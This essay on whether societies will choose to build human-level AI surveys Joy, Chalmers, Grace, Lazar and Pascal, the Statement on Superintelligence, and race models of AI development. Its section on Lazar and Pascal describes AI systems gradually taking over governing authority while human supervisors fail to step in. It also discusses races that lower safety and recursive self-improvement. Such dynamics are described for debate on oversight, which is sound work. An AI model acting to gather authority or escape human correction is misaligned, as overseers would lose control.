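# Will Society Decide Whether to Build Human-Level AI, or Will It Arrive Without a Decision?

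## What it would mean to decide before building human-level AI

Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do, at least as well as a typical person. Some researchers have treated it as the goal of their field since the 1950s, and several large AI companies now openly say they are pursuing it. A country or group of countries might weigh the reasons for and against building AGI, then permit, delay or refuse it. Or AGI might result from many research budgets and business plans combined, without any society choosing it or anyone having had a chance to refuse it.

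Whether society makes this decision matters even to people who expect the technology to do good. Much technical work on AI safety concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), a paper on the evolutionary value of intelligence, objects that alignment presupposes an answer to the earlier question of whether to build such systems at all. If some of the risks come from general intelligence itself rather than from mistakes in building it, solving alignment would not remove them. The paper does not conclude that anyone should prohibit AGI, but it asks for a justification beyond the ability to build it, which nobody has to give if the technology arrives without a decision.

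By December 2026, the question is partly about the past. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that, within ten days in November, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for 167 years, though people still set the research agenda. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 97.6% on the top tier of the FrontierMath mathematics test and 72.6% on a test of operating a computer. The model is less dependable than those scores suggest. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, reports that it can work alone for 12 hours if a 50% success rate is acceptable, but for only 70 minutes if the rate has to be 80%.

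### Human-level AI, superintelligence and the decision point

The deadline for deciding whether to build human-level AI depends on how it is defined, and definitions differ. OpenAI's 2018 charter, quoted in *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a well-educated adult as the standard. It draws on the tests psychologists give to people, divides cognition into ten abilities worth 10% each, and counts 100% as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, with GPT-5 getting full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

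A system could meet one of those two definitions and not the other. Hendrycks and colleagues write that they are measuring human-level AI and not "economy-level" AI, so a system might take over a great deal of paid work while still failing their memory tests. The time for a decision would then have passed under OpenAI's definition but not under theirs. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" is a social comparison and not a property of a machine, because people differ enormously in ability, schooling and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks or way of adding up the results. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that the definition favoured by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, covers only cognitive tasks and leaves out physical ones such as walking. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard such disputes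 as disagreements about values, since each definition ranks some kinds of work above others. If they are right, better measurement will not end the argument, and whoever chooses the definition will also determine when a society should have decided.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, suggests that "far" means at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Superintelligence differs from human-level AI in its level of ability, which is independent of breadth. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, points out that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He also notes that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, a claim that a later section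 discusses. A society could consistently accept human-level AI and refuse superintelligence.

A decision point is a moment before a capability exists when someone with the authority and power to stop its development considers whether to build it. A society that carefully considered human-level AI and went ahead would have made a decision just as much as one that banned it. Even a good debate is not a decision point if none of the participants could stop the development.

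### Five conditions

A decision point may occur within a single company's boardroom, so finding one does not show that a society decided. A society decides only if five conditions hold.

1. People can recognise the capability before it arrives. The physicists at the first atomic test in 1945 knew what a successful explosion would prove, whereas researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI.
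2. There is time to act. The Pugwash conferences, at which scientists discuss arms control, began in 1957, which the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, judged to be roughly 15 years too late.
3. Some body has the authority to refuse. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think", one of many cases that Matthijs Maas lists in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022).
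4. A refusal would bind everyone able to build. DARPA's choice governed DARPA's money, and other funders of AI remained free to carry on.
5. The people affected have a say. *The Right to AI* (2025) traces this principle to the democratic theorists Robert Dahl and Jürgen Habermas, and an elected legislature would meet it where a vote of company directors would not.

The futurist David Wood gives a similar but shorter list. In his Transpolitica chapter, *To AGI or not AGI?*, he asks whether countries could coordinate worldwide, whether preventing AGI is desirable, and whether there is a clear line between AGI and lesser AI. The question about coordination matches the fourth of the five conditions. Wood imagines a group of countries agreeing first and then using economic sanctions against those outside it, and he thinks a worldwide commitment is credible if someone could make a compelling enough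 argument for it. The five conditions don't include desirability because that is what a society would be deciding.

Wood has most trouble with the line between AGI and other AI work. In 2021 four DeepMind researchers hypothesised that training a system to maximise reward could be enough to produce general intelligence. Wood calls this a minority view but thinks it would be rash to rule it out. If it is correct, enlarging an existing system might turn it into AGI, and a ban on AGI would have to cover ordinary engineering. Wood thinks it extremely unlikely that anyone could halt all the projects that might bring AGI closer, and he proposes matching the effort spent on capability with effort on safety.

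This is a serious difficulty for the first condition, but the condition can be read too strictly. Laws often draw a line through a continuum. Legislatures set the age of majority at eighteen, for example, even though no biological change happens on that birthday. A society would need an observable threshold that comes early enough, but the threshold could be fairly arbitrary, provided that builders could not easily evade it. The five conditions can also be met to different degrees. A parliament that could bind only its own country's companies would still have decided part of the question.

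### Four ways a decision can be missing

Sometimes nobody foresaw the result. Joy warned that the last step towards a dangerous technology could come suddenly, like the news that someone had cloned a mammal, and need not be large and hard like the last step towards the atomic bomb. The authorities may then have enough power to intervene but no opportunity to use it.

A foreseeable result can also arrive in steps too small to refuse. Joy described a series of advances, each sensible on its own, that together create great power and danger. When he took his worries to Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them, and he was at peace with this. But gradual change can also lead a society somewhere it never chose to go, because no single step looks like the one to debate.

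Rivalry can lead to human-level AI even when every party sees the danger, has enough time to decide, and would prefer that nobody build it. Each builds because it expects the others to. They lack a decision not to build that binds everyone, and without one, any party that holds back simply loses to the others.

Finally, a few people may choose for everyone. Before the first atomic test, the physicists considered whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere. By Joy's account, a revised calculation put the chance of destroying the world at three in a million, and they went ahead. Edward Teller, whose calculation had raised the alarm, said he later ruled the possibility out entirely. This was a real decision point, because the people involved had identified a danger, estimated its likelihood and could have stopped, but the rest of the world shared the risk without having a say.

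Actual cases mix these four. The bomb project started as a race against Hitler but continued after Germany surrendered. Joy attributed this to momentum and quoted the physicist Freeman Dyson's verdict on the bombing of Japan, that "nobody had the courage or the foresight to say no". Distinguishing the four is still useful because they call for different remedies. Better forecasting and testing might fix a failure of foresight but would do little about a race. A treaty might end a race but still leave the choice with a handful of officials.

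### Joy, de Garis and Chalmers

People were arguing about whether anyone would make this choice long before the present systems existed. Joy was chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems when a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 1998 persuaded him that intelligent robots could be possible by about 2030. His essay in the magazine *Wired* grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology. All three could produce things that copy themselves, and small groups could misuse them with knowledge alone, without rare materials or large plants. He rejected defensive shields and escape into space as solutions. The remaining option was what he called relinquishment: limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

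Joy's precedent was biological weapons. The United States gave up developing them without waiting for other countries, reasoning that they were hard to create but easy to copy, so developing them would arm its enemies. An international convention followed in 1972. Joy saw that the parallel was imperfect, because governments had developed nuclear weapons in national laboratories and their tests released radioactivity that others could measure, whereas companies were developing the new technologies for sale. Checking that companies had stopped would mean inspecting private businesses on a scale nobody had tried.

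Max More, in a reply reprinted as KurzweilAI's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), called Joy's idea unrealistic and faulted him for ignoring earlier thinking on the subject. This is too sweeping as a claim about technology in general. Maas points out that people underestimate how often restraint has happened because existing weapons are easier to remember than abandoned ones. States gave up most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. But Maas doesn't think restraint would be easy with AI either. In the past, it was often easier because development took a long time and produced nothing profitable along the way, or because a single institution controlled the work. Both conditions are much weaker for AI.

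Hugo de Garis, who was building artificial brains at Xiamen University in China, predicted in a 2005 book that humanity would fight over whether to build "artilects", machines with mental capacities trillions of trillions of times the human level. In his 2008 summary, *The Artilect War*, household robots grow smarter every year until people begin to ask whether to set an upper limit. Political parties form: "Cosmists" favour building artilects, "Terrans" oppose it, and "Cyborgs" want to become artilects themselves. Assassinations and sabotage follow, and late in the century a war kills billions. At the end of his talks, de Garis asked audiences to vote on whether to build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe humanity out. The vote usually split somewhere between 60/40 and 40/60, though people who attend talks on artilects are a poor guide to wider opinion.

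This forecast grants a surprising number of the five conditions. Everybody sees the machines coming, they have decades to argue, and the Terrans object that the Cosmists would gamble with the lives of people who never agreed to it. Yet de Garis describes no vote or treaty that settles the matter peacefully. He had already written in 2001, in *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, that economic and military pressures made the rise of the artilect probably inevitable. His forecast suggests that a society can debate a technology bitterly and still not decide about it.

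Chalmers's argument has three premises, each qualified by "absent defeaters": human-level AI will come before long, AI beyond the human level will follow soon after, and superintelligence will follow soon after that. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI before 2040. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent beings from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of resources. Others are motivational, because people may become disinclined to build such systems or may actively prevent their creation by legal, financial or military means. In *The Singularity*, a 2012 reply to critics of his earlier paper with the same main title, Chalmers describes the motivational kind as "disinterest or deciding not to create successor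 systems".

The argument assumes that anyone who can do something, wants to do it enough and meets no great obstacle will do it. The forecast therefore treats building human-level AI as the default and a choice not to build it as an exception that needs explaining. This does not show that nobody will refuse. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people would be unwilling to build it, but he found it far from obvious that there would be any defeaters.

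The two motivational defeaters require very different things, however. Disinclination stops the technology only if everyone capable of building it is disinclined, so disinclination among most humans, which Chalmers thought possible, would not be enough. Prevention requires a body strong enough to stop those who are still willing, and Chalmers doubted that prevention could succeed indefinitely. When he discussed the subject at West Point, the US military academy, cadets and staff agreed that their government would not even try to prevent the technology, because holding back would raise the chance that a foreign power built it first.

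Chalmers's analysis also bears on when a society should decide. The runaway improvement he described does not require general intelligence. Any capacity that helps create systems with more of that capacity could drive it, and his example is programming ability. In principle the process could begin below the human level, so a public that waits for "human-level" AI to hold its debate may start too late. Defeaters can also arise at each of the three steps. Someone who believes that human-level AI is already here can still ask whether anyone will decide about superintelligence, although Chalmers observed that by that stage the systems themselves might be disinclined to build their successors.

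## The view that societies can choose first, and should

Chalmers took building human-level AI as the default and treated refusal as what needs explaining. Other writers reject that default. They think a society can decide whether to build human-level AI before anyone does, and most of them think it should. These are separate claims. Someone could think that a country is able to stop the work but that engineers and investors have every right to continue, or that the public deserves a say but has no chance of getting one.

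### Whether a choice is possible

The researcher Katja Grace (2022) argued for the first claim in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay for people who already feared that AI might cause human extinction. She complained that many of them had spent a decade and a half on the enormous task of designing a safe superintelligence, yet dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious to consider. She uses "slowing down" to mean reducing the general pace of progress, moving effort from riskier work to safer work, or halting some kinds of work until people can be confident that the work is safe.

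Grace begins by pointing out that people build few of the technologies they could. Nobody makes machines for spreading caviar on roads, for example, because they would have no value. But people who call technology inevitable have useful inventions in mind, so she also lists valuable technologies that worries about safety or ethics have held back, including nuclear energy, human cloning, geoengineering and much medical research. She admits that she is guessing at the economic value of some of these, but if she is right about even a few, the prospect of profit does not guarantee that anyone will build a technology.

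Economic incentives can be weak even when nobody resists them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI treat every force as either zero or unlimited. They would then dismiss a delay because it can't last for ever, or a rule because some project will evade it.

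Grace thinks people have no real economic incentive to build an AI that would probably destroy the world, themselves included. Such a machine would be as useless to them as the caviar spreader. They might still build it by mistake, or because the scientific glory would come early and the harm later. The incentive also depends on what developers believe. Those who think disaster unlikely see an enormous benefit in building the AI, and Grace accepts that few people are as pessimistic as her extreme case requires. She models the cases in between as races between rivals, which the next section covers.

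Grace argues that stopping everyone may not require a world government or a treaty that every party is tempted to break, because people coordinate all the time without either. People everywhere avoid eating sand because they know it does them no good. Hardly anyone wears Victorian dress in the street, even among those who think it looks better than modern clothes, because it isn't socially acceptable. Norms about what people may say in public can hold even when few believe in the reasons for them, because people who fail to enforce them risk punishment too.

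If AI is dangerous to everyone who might build it, spreading good information could be enough, as with sand. If opinion is divided, stigma could still reduce the number of people building it, and separate countries could pass similar laws for similar reasons without negotiating. Grace points out that countries have largely held back from genetically altering people without any explicit agreement, even though doing so might make them more competitive. She also guesses, while saying she has little evidence, that persuading the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would slow AI down a decent amount.

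Much of this shows that a technology can fail to arrive without a society deciding against it, as with sand, which nobody deliberated about. If a stigma spread through AI laboratories, or ten executives lost their nerve, no public body would have considered the question, and the people affected would have had no formal say. This need not be a problem for Grace, who aims to avoid a catastrophe, because restraint serves that aim however it comes about. But her best evidence that societies can decide comes from the cases on her list where a legislature or regulator acted.

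The journalist Garrison Lovely made the argument for a general audience in The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said in 2019, "Technology happens because it is possible." Lovely replies that it happens because people make it happen. He concedes that nobody can rule out AGI if humanity lasts for many millennia. But people who call AGI inevitable usually mean that it is imminent and that resistance is futile, and he thinks humans can control the timing far more than those people admit. It matters a great deal whether AGI takes five years or a hundred. He also asks why anyone who thought AGI inevitable would bother to persuade others of it.

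Lovely's additions to Grace's argument are mostly political. Companies may want to remove workers from production, but governments also care about employment, social stability and sometimes democracy, and popular movements can change what governments want. Ronald Reagan firmly opposed disarmament until the Nuclear Freeze movement, which had millions of supporters, changed his mind. Lovely thinks that regulating the pursuit of AGI should in many ways be easier than giving up fossil fuels, which supply 82% of the world's energy, because AGI does not exist and so nobody depends on it. Governments could also regulate the specialised chips that training the most advanced models requires in huge numbers.

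Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Lovely notes that the computing power needed to train GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019, had existed for more than a decade, but people did not know whether training such a model was worth doing. Penicillin's eleven-year delay is a similar case. Nobody chose these delays; they happened because people did not know what the technology was worth, and people no longer have that ignorance about AI. The comparison with fossil fuels also fails once economies come to rely on systems close to human level. So Lovely's argument supports acting early better than it supports the idea that a society can act whenever it likes.

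Calling AGI inevitable may make society less likely to choose whether to build it. The AI Now Institute argues in *The AGI Mythology* that the promise of imminent AGI skews many debates about AI's effects on society and makes the present course appear unavoidable. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against a race to superintelligence, calls the supposed inevitability "a choice masquerading as fate" in his essay *Keep the Future Human*. If people don't organise because they believe AGI is inevitable, their belief can help bring it about. That is a reason to distrust claims of inevitability from those who profit by them, though it doesn't show that the claims are false.

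### Whether a choice is owed

Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alex Pascal, a former adviser in the Biden White House, think a democracy has a duty to debate AGI before it arrives. Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, start from the idea that in a democracy the people are sovereign and govern as equals, at least through representatives. They argue that AGI could disrupt the economy, politics and culture more than any earlier invention, and that its arrival is a choice being made by a few people at very few companies. They call this "self-evidently undemocratic", and they do not think a company's board can adequately represent everyone whose life would change. (The paper's cover is dated March 2023, but the text refers to 2023 as a past year, and an earlier version, *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, came out in February 2024.)

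They observe that public debate has focused on guardrails, the rules that limit harm while companies pursue AGI. They consider guardrails necessary but insufficient, because a democracy also has to ask whether it wants AGI at all. They want a "greenlight", an explicit decision in favor of building it. This standard is demanding because the law ordinarily lets a company develop anything that isn't forbidden, whereas a greenlight requirement would bar companies from developing AGI until the public approved it.

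An obvious objection is that no electorate approved the car or the internet in advance, though both changed nearly everyone's life. If large effects alone created a duty to decide first, democracies would have been neglecting it for centuries. Lazar and Pascal's view of what would happen if AGI worked gives a better reason to treat it differently.

Suppose engineers solve alignment and AGI does what people ask. A system that outperforms most people at cognitive tasks would very likely also be better at governing, which consists of designing, applying and enforcing rules. Clubs, workplaces and government agencies would have good reason to give it authority. Once it carried out tasks better than people did, they would be tempted to let it choose the tasks, and later set their priorities. Lazar and Pascal compare this process, in which nobody seizes power and the machine never rebels, to an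 absent-minded walk.

They do not expect human supervisors to prevent this. Decades of work on automation suggest to them that people who rely on a machine will fail to step in at critical moments. A system designed to be controllable may therefore have no one controlling it, and using some AGIs to control others would not put people back in charge. A democracy can usually let an invention like the car come first and regulate it afterwards, because voters keep the power to correct their mistakes. If AGI might weaken that power, voters have to decide beforehand.

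Some AI companies have consulted the public about how their systems should behave, and Lazar and Pascal credit these efforts with noteworthy improvements. But they argue that "democratic inputs" are not democratic control, because a company that accepts inputs has already set the agenda and decides where inputs are welcome. Developing AGI will involve many choices, such as how to source and filter training data, on which the public interest conflicts with investors' returns. With tens of billions of dollars at stake, they expect investors' interests to prevail, whatever a company's legal structure. They cite the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when the non-profit board dismissed Altman and he was back within days.

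A company's consultation is not a decision point, however many people take part, because the participants cannot stop the project. To give the public real control, Lazar and Pascal want deep democratic oversight of private development and a strong public programme of AI research run purely in the public interest. They mention the US National AI Research Resource as a possible start, but say it would need roughly ten times the commitment.

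### The Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute launched a campaign for something similar. Its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, in *New statement calls for not building superintelligence*, wanted the risk to be far lower than it is now, though not zero. Russell's description fits the first condition better than the second, because a public that believed superintelligence was safe could still withhold its support, perhaps for the reasons Lazar and Pascal give,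 and the prohibition would stand.

The text covers less than its supporters sometimes suggest. It concerns only superintelligence, so a country could adopt it and still build human-level AI. It also names no body to judge whether scientists agree, measure public support or enforce the prohibition. "Buy-in" is vague too. It could mean a binding vote or favourable opinion after companies have framed the question, and Lazar and Pascal would count such opinion as an input.

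The signatories are unusually varied. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, also signed, as did evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope on AI, a former president of Ireland, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) dates the launch to 22 October. By the end of the month, the call had almost 65,000 signatures, according to the Future of Life Institute.

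The institute has since published two conflicting totals. The statement's site showed 71,390 signatures in July 2026, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters gave 134,015 in June. If the lower figure is right, about nine in ten signatures came in the first ten days. Neither total is much evidence of public buy-in, since signatories are self-selected. The names are better evidence that opposition to a race for superintelligence crosses party lines.

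Unions and religious groups have since taken up the demand. The organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. The text, which appears in Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, repeats both conditions and adds a third that comes closer to a decision point. If it is not obvious that people could control a highly autonomous system, an independent body with real authority to prohibit the system would have to review it before development.

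The calls became more urgent in September 2026. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot. That month heads of state issued a joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Brakel (2026) responded for the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies*, calling for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that do the same.

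### Lives lost to delay

If AGI could cure diseases, people will die while a society decides whether to build it. Grace acknowledges with some sympathy that reaching a much better world a little later is fine for posterity, but people alive today might die just before it arrives. One of the restraints she lists is that US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s. She cites the ban to show that restraint is common, but it also shows that restraint can be deadly. Strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide during the ban, though nobody knows how many of them a vaccine would have saved.

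Grace replies that narrower AI could deliver much of the benefit. Applying existing techniques to medicine might do a lot for health and longevity without anyone building a general agent. Lovely, in The Guardian, also says that slowing future systems would not mean giving up existing ones or specialised medical AI. This argument was easier to defend in 2022 than it is now, when a general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra excels at advanced mathematics. If the most useful systems for research turn out to be general ones, limiting generality would sacrifice more of the benefit than Grace allowed. The Statement on Superintelligence avoids part of this problem because it would permit a system that was superhuman at medicine and ordinary at most other things.

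About 60 million people die each year, out of some 8 billion. If AGI would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, which is the assumption most favorable to the objection, then delaying it by a year would let 0.75% of everyone alive die. Counting only people alive now, the delay would still save more of them than it loses, on average, if it lowered the chance that AI kills everybody by more than 0.75 percentage points. The median machine-learning researcher in a survey that Grace cites put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%, so a year's delay would have to remove between a thirteenth and a seventh of that risk.

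The same figures count against an open-ended prohibition. After about 13 years, the delay would have led to more deaths than it could prevent, even if it completely removed a 10% risk of extinction. Counting future generations would justify a far longer delay, because extinction would prevent all of them from living. A longer delay would also be justified if AGI saved fewer than 60 million people a year, as it surely would at first, or if narrower AI saved some of those people in the meantime.

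It is harder to say how much risk a year of delay removes. Grace argues that each year gives humanity eight billion extra person-years, only a tiny part of which needs to go into useful work, and that politics and public opinion can shift quickly, as opinion did in February 2020. But she also says speed might be safer, because fast progress now could mean fewer sudden jumps later, and because safety research may work better on more advanced systems, in which case it would be wiser to pause later. She thinks these considerations could go either way. A short, well-timed pause is therefore much easier to defend on grounds of lives saved than a long one that begins at once.

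### Judging what does not yet exist

Grace argues that regulators and voters could slow AGI although nobody has seen what it does yet and they may know less about it than its developers, because "obstruction doesn't need discernment". Making a car run badly takes much less knowledge than making it run well. Poorly informed rules slow things down every day, usually by accident, and public dislike has seriously impaired genetic engineering even though most people don't understand how it works.

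This is a reasonable defence of slowing AI down, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that a society can choose. A public that obstructs whatever it dislikes has not weighed its options, and could block a beneficial system as easily as a ruinous one. Lazar and Pascal want the public to greenlight AGI, which requires understanding that obstruction doesn't, because the public ought to have some idea of what it is approving.

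A better reply separates the technical question of whether a system will stay under control, which the Statement leaves to scientists, from the question of whether people want machines that could replace them at work or govern their institutions. The second question is about values, on which developers have no special expertise. Voters without technical training already decide such questions when they vote on nuclear power or going to war. They may still judge badly, since they would be choosing between imagined futures. But developers are imagining those futures too, and if everyone waits until the facts are known, the technology will already exist when they choose.

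### Refusal on behalf of other people

A majority that refuses AGI may also decide for people who had no vote. If the United States and a few allies stopped the work and cut off the supply of advanced chips, a patient in Nigeria might lose a treatment because of elections she couldn't vote in. Lazar and Pascal write about what democracies should do, but their principle that people should have a say in a technology that transforms their lives also applies to people outside those democracies.

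Building AGI would also change the lives of billions who never agreed to it, so a lack of consent cannot by itself favour going ahead. Supporters of a prohibition can add that a later vote could lift it, whereas AGI may be impossible to undo. That difference matters, but lifting the prohibition later would not help people who die before then.

Wider participation would ease the problem. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* (Ovadya, 2023) proposes new democratic processes, including representative deliberations, that could work across borders and even globally. Grace describes similar laws arising separately in many places. Each country would then bind only itself, but any country without such a law would remain free to build human-level AI. Lovely suggests treaties that share the benefits of advanced AI widely while limiting how fast companies scale it up. These would partly compensate people abroad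 for a decision they did not make, but would not give them a vote on it.

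## The view that competition leaves no real choice

Treaties like those Lovely suggests work only if rival countries sign and keep them, and many people doubt that rivals would. They expect companies and governments that fear falling behind to build human-level AI however much a society debates it. In their view, one country's refusal would change little except who built it first.

This view holds that somebody will eventually build whatever is useful and possible, and that rivals must build human-level AI now, even if all of them would rather wait. If only the first claim is true, a society might still have decades to decide.

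### Technological completion and selection by competition

In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) states the long-run claim precisely as the technological completion conjecture. It holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Even if funders neglect a line of research for decades, work elsewhere can open an indirect route to the same capability, or improve instruments and understanding until a tiny effort is enough to complete the neglected research.

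The conjecture would still apply if only AI research were banned, because the rest of science would continue. But it contains no dates, so even a century's delay is consistent with it. Bostrom accepts that funding decisions can bring some capabilities sooner than others. He also points out that people may obtain a capability and never use it.

He describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be impossible to achieve with any amount of effort, or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research in general continued. A permanent refusal to build human-level AI would be an example of the second. So nobody can cite the conjecture as proof that such a refusal is impossible, since the conjecture is true only if no such refusal occurs.

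Unlike Bostrom's conjecture, the theory that the political scientist Allan Dafoe named military–economic adaptationism in 2015 centers on rivalry. In his account, societies make different choices about technology, and some choices bring more wealth or military strength than others. Societies that gain more expand, or their rivals copy them, while the rest decline or fall under someone else's control. Over time, the technologies and institutions that remain are the ones that competition rewards, whether or not anyone wanted them.

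Dafoe tried to defend part of technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. Scholars mostly use the term to dismiss each other's claims. Their usual alternative is constructivism, which explains technologies by the values and politics of the people who make them. Dafoe argued that both can be right at different scales. A historian may find that engineers and voters made real choices at every step in the development of one city's tramways, but that over five centuries of European war, states with better guns and larger economies replaced the others.

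This makes the theory a better guide to change over centuries than to the next few years. Selection also requires rivals who are free to choose differently and who suffer for choosing badly. An agreement that bound all of them would remove the pressure, and a country that gave up a weapon in peacetime might suffer no harm for a generation. A bad choice can hurt an AI company sooner, because its customers can switch within months to a competitor with a better model.

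### A model of the race

Competition might also affect how carefully people build AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

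A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e = 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum capability µ determines how much skill counts compared with recklessness. When µ is small, a team can overtake almost any rival by dropping its precautions.

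Suppose two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 1, don't know how capable anyone is, including themselves. Both have settled on the same safety level s, and one considers lowering its own by 0.01. This would raise its chance of winning by about 0.01. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth nothing, so it would gain about 0.01 × s. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster, so it would lose 0.01 × ½. The team gains overall whenever s is above ½. Both teams therefore keep cutting until s is ½. At that level, neither can do better by changing alone (a Nash equilibrium), and the chance of disaster is 50%.

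If µ is 2 instead, skill matters more, so the same cut in safety raises the chance of winning by only half as much, and both teams keep full precautions. In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities choose a safety level of s = µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or 1 if that is smaller. More teams can lower safety because each is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. With five teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, safety falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 60%.

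More information usually makes things worse. A team that knows only its own capability will gamble if it knows that it is weak. If everybody's capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.4, it can afford a safety level of only 0.4, because if it were any more careful, its rival could overtake it and still keep some precautions. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when µ = 2:

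| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

There are exceptions. When skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capabilities, adding teams lowers the risk, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took big risks. When skill and enmity are both low, public information can be safer than private information, though ignorance is never more dangerous than either. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI research was close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. Developers now publish test scores with each new model, so the field has presumably moved towards the public case.

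The model is evidence of how dangerous a race could be, but much weaker evidence that a race is unavoidable. In the model, no team can decline to build and no group of teams can agree to stop, so somebody always builds the AI. Armstrong and colleagues recommend changing the conditions of the race by merging teams or building trust between them, and suggest that friendlier teams could agree to take more precautions than they would at the model's equilibrium.

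### When one builder is enough

The teams in that model want to beat each other. But Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show how a technology can arrive against most people's judgement even if everyone able to build it cares only about the common good. Suppose that building some AI would be a mistake, and that ten groups able to build it each have an independent 20% chance of deciding that they should. The probability that all ten hold back is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so the probability that at least one builds the AI is about 89%. For N groups that each go ahead with probability p, it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

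Although no group in this example is especially rash, the most optimistic one decides for all of them, and with more groups the highest estimate tends to be further above the truth. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the goods are worth. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, and one landowner, Thomas Austin, did. He reportedly expected that a few would do little harm and provide some hunting, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

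The 89% figure assumes that the ten groups judge independently. If they formed three camps, each with one shared view and a 20% chance of error, the probability that somebody went ahead would fall to 49%. If all ten shared a single view, it would fall to 20%. Pooling their evidence would help even more, because averaging ten independent estimates cancels much of the error. If the errors follow a bell curve, as Bostrom and colleagues assume in their examples, the pooled estimate would come out in favour of building only about 0.4% of the time.

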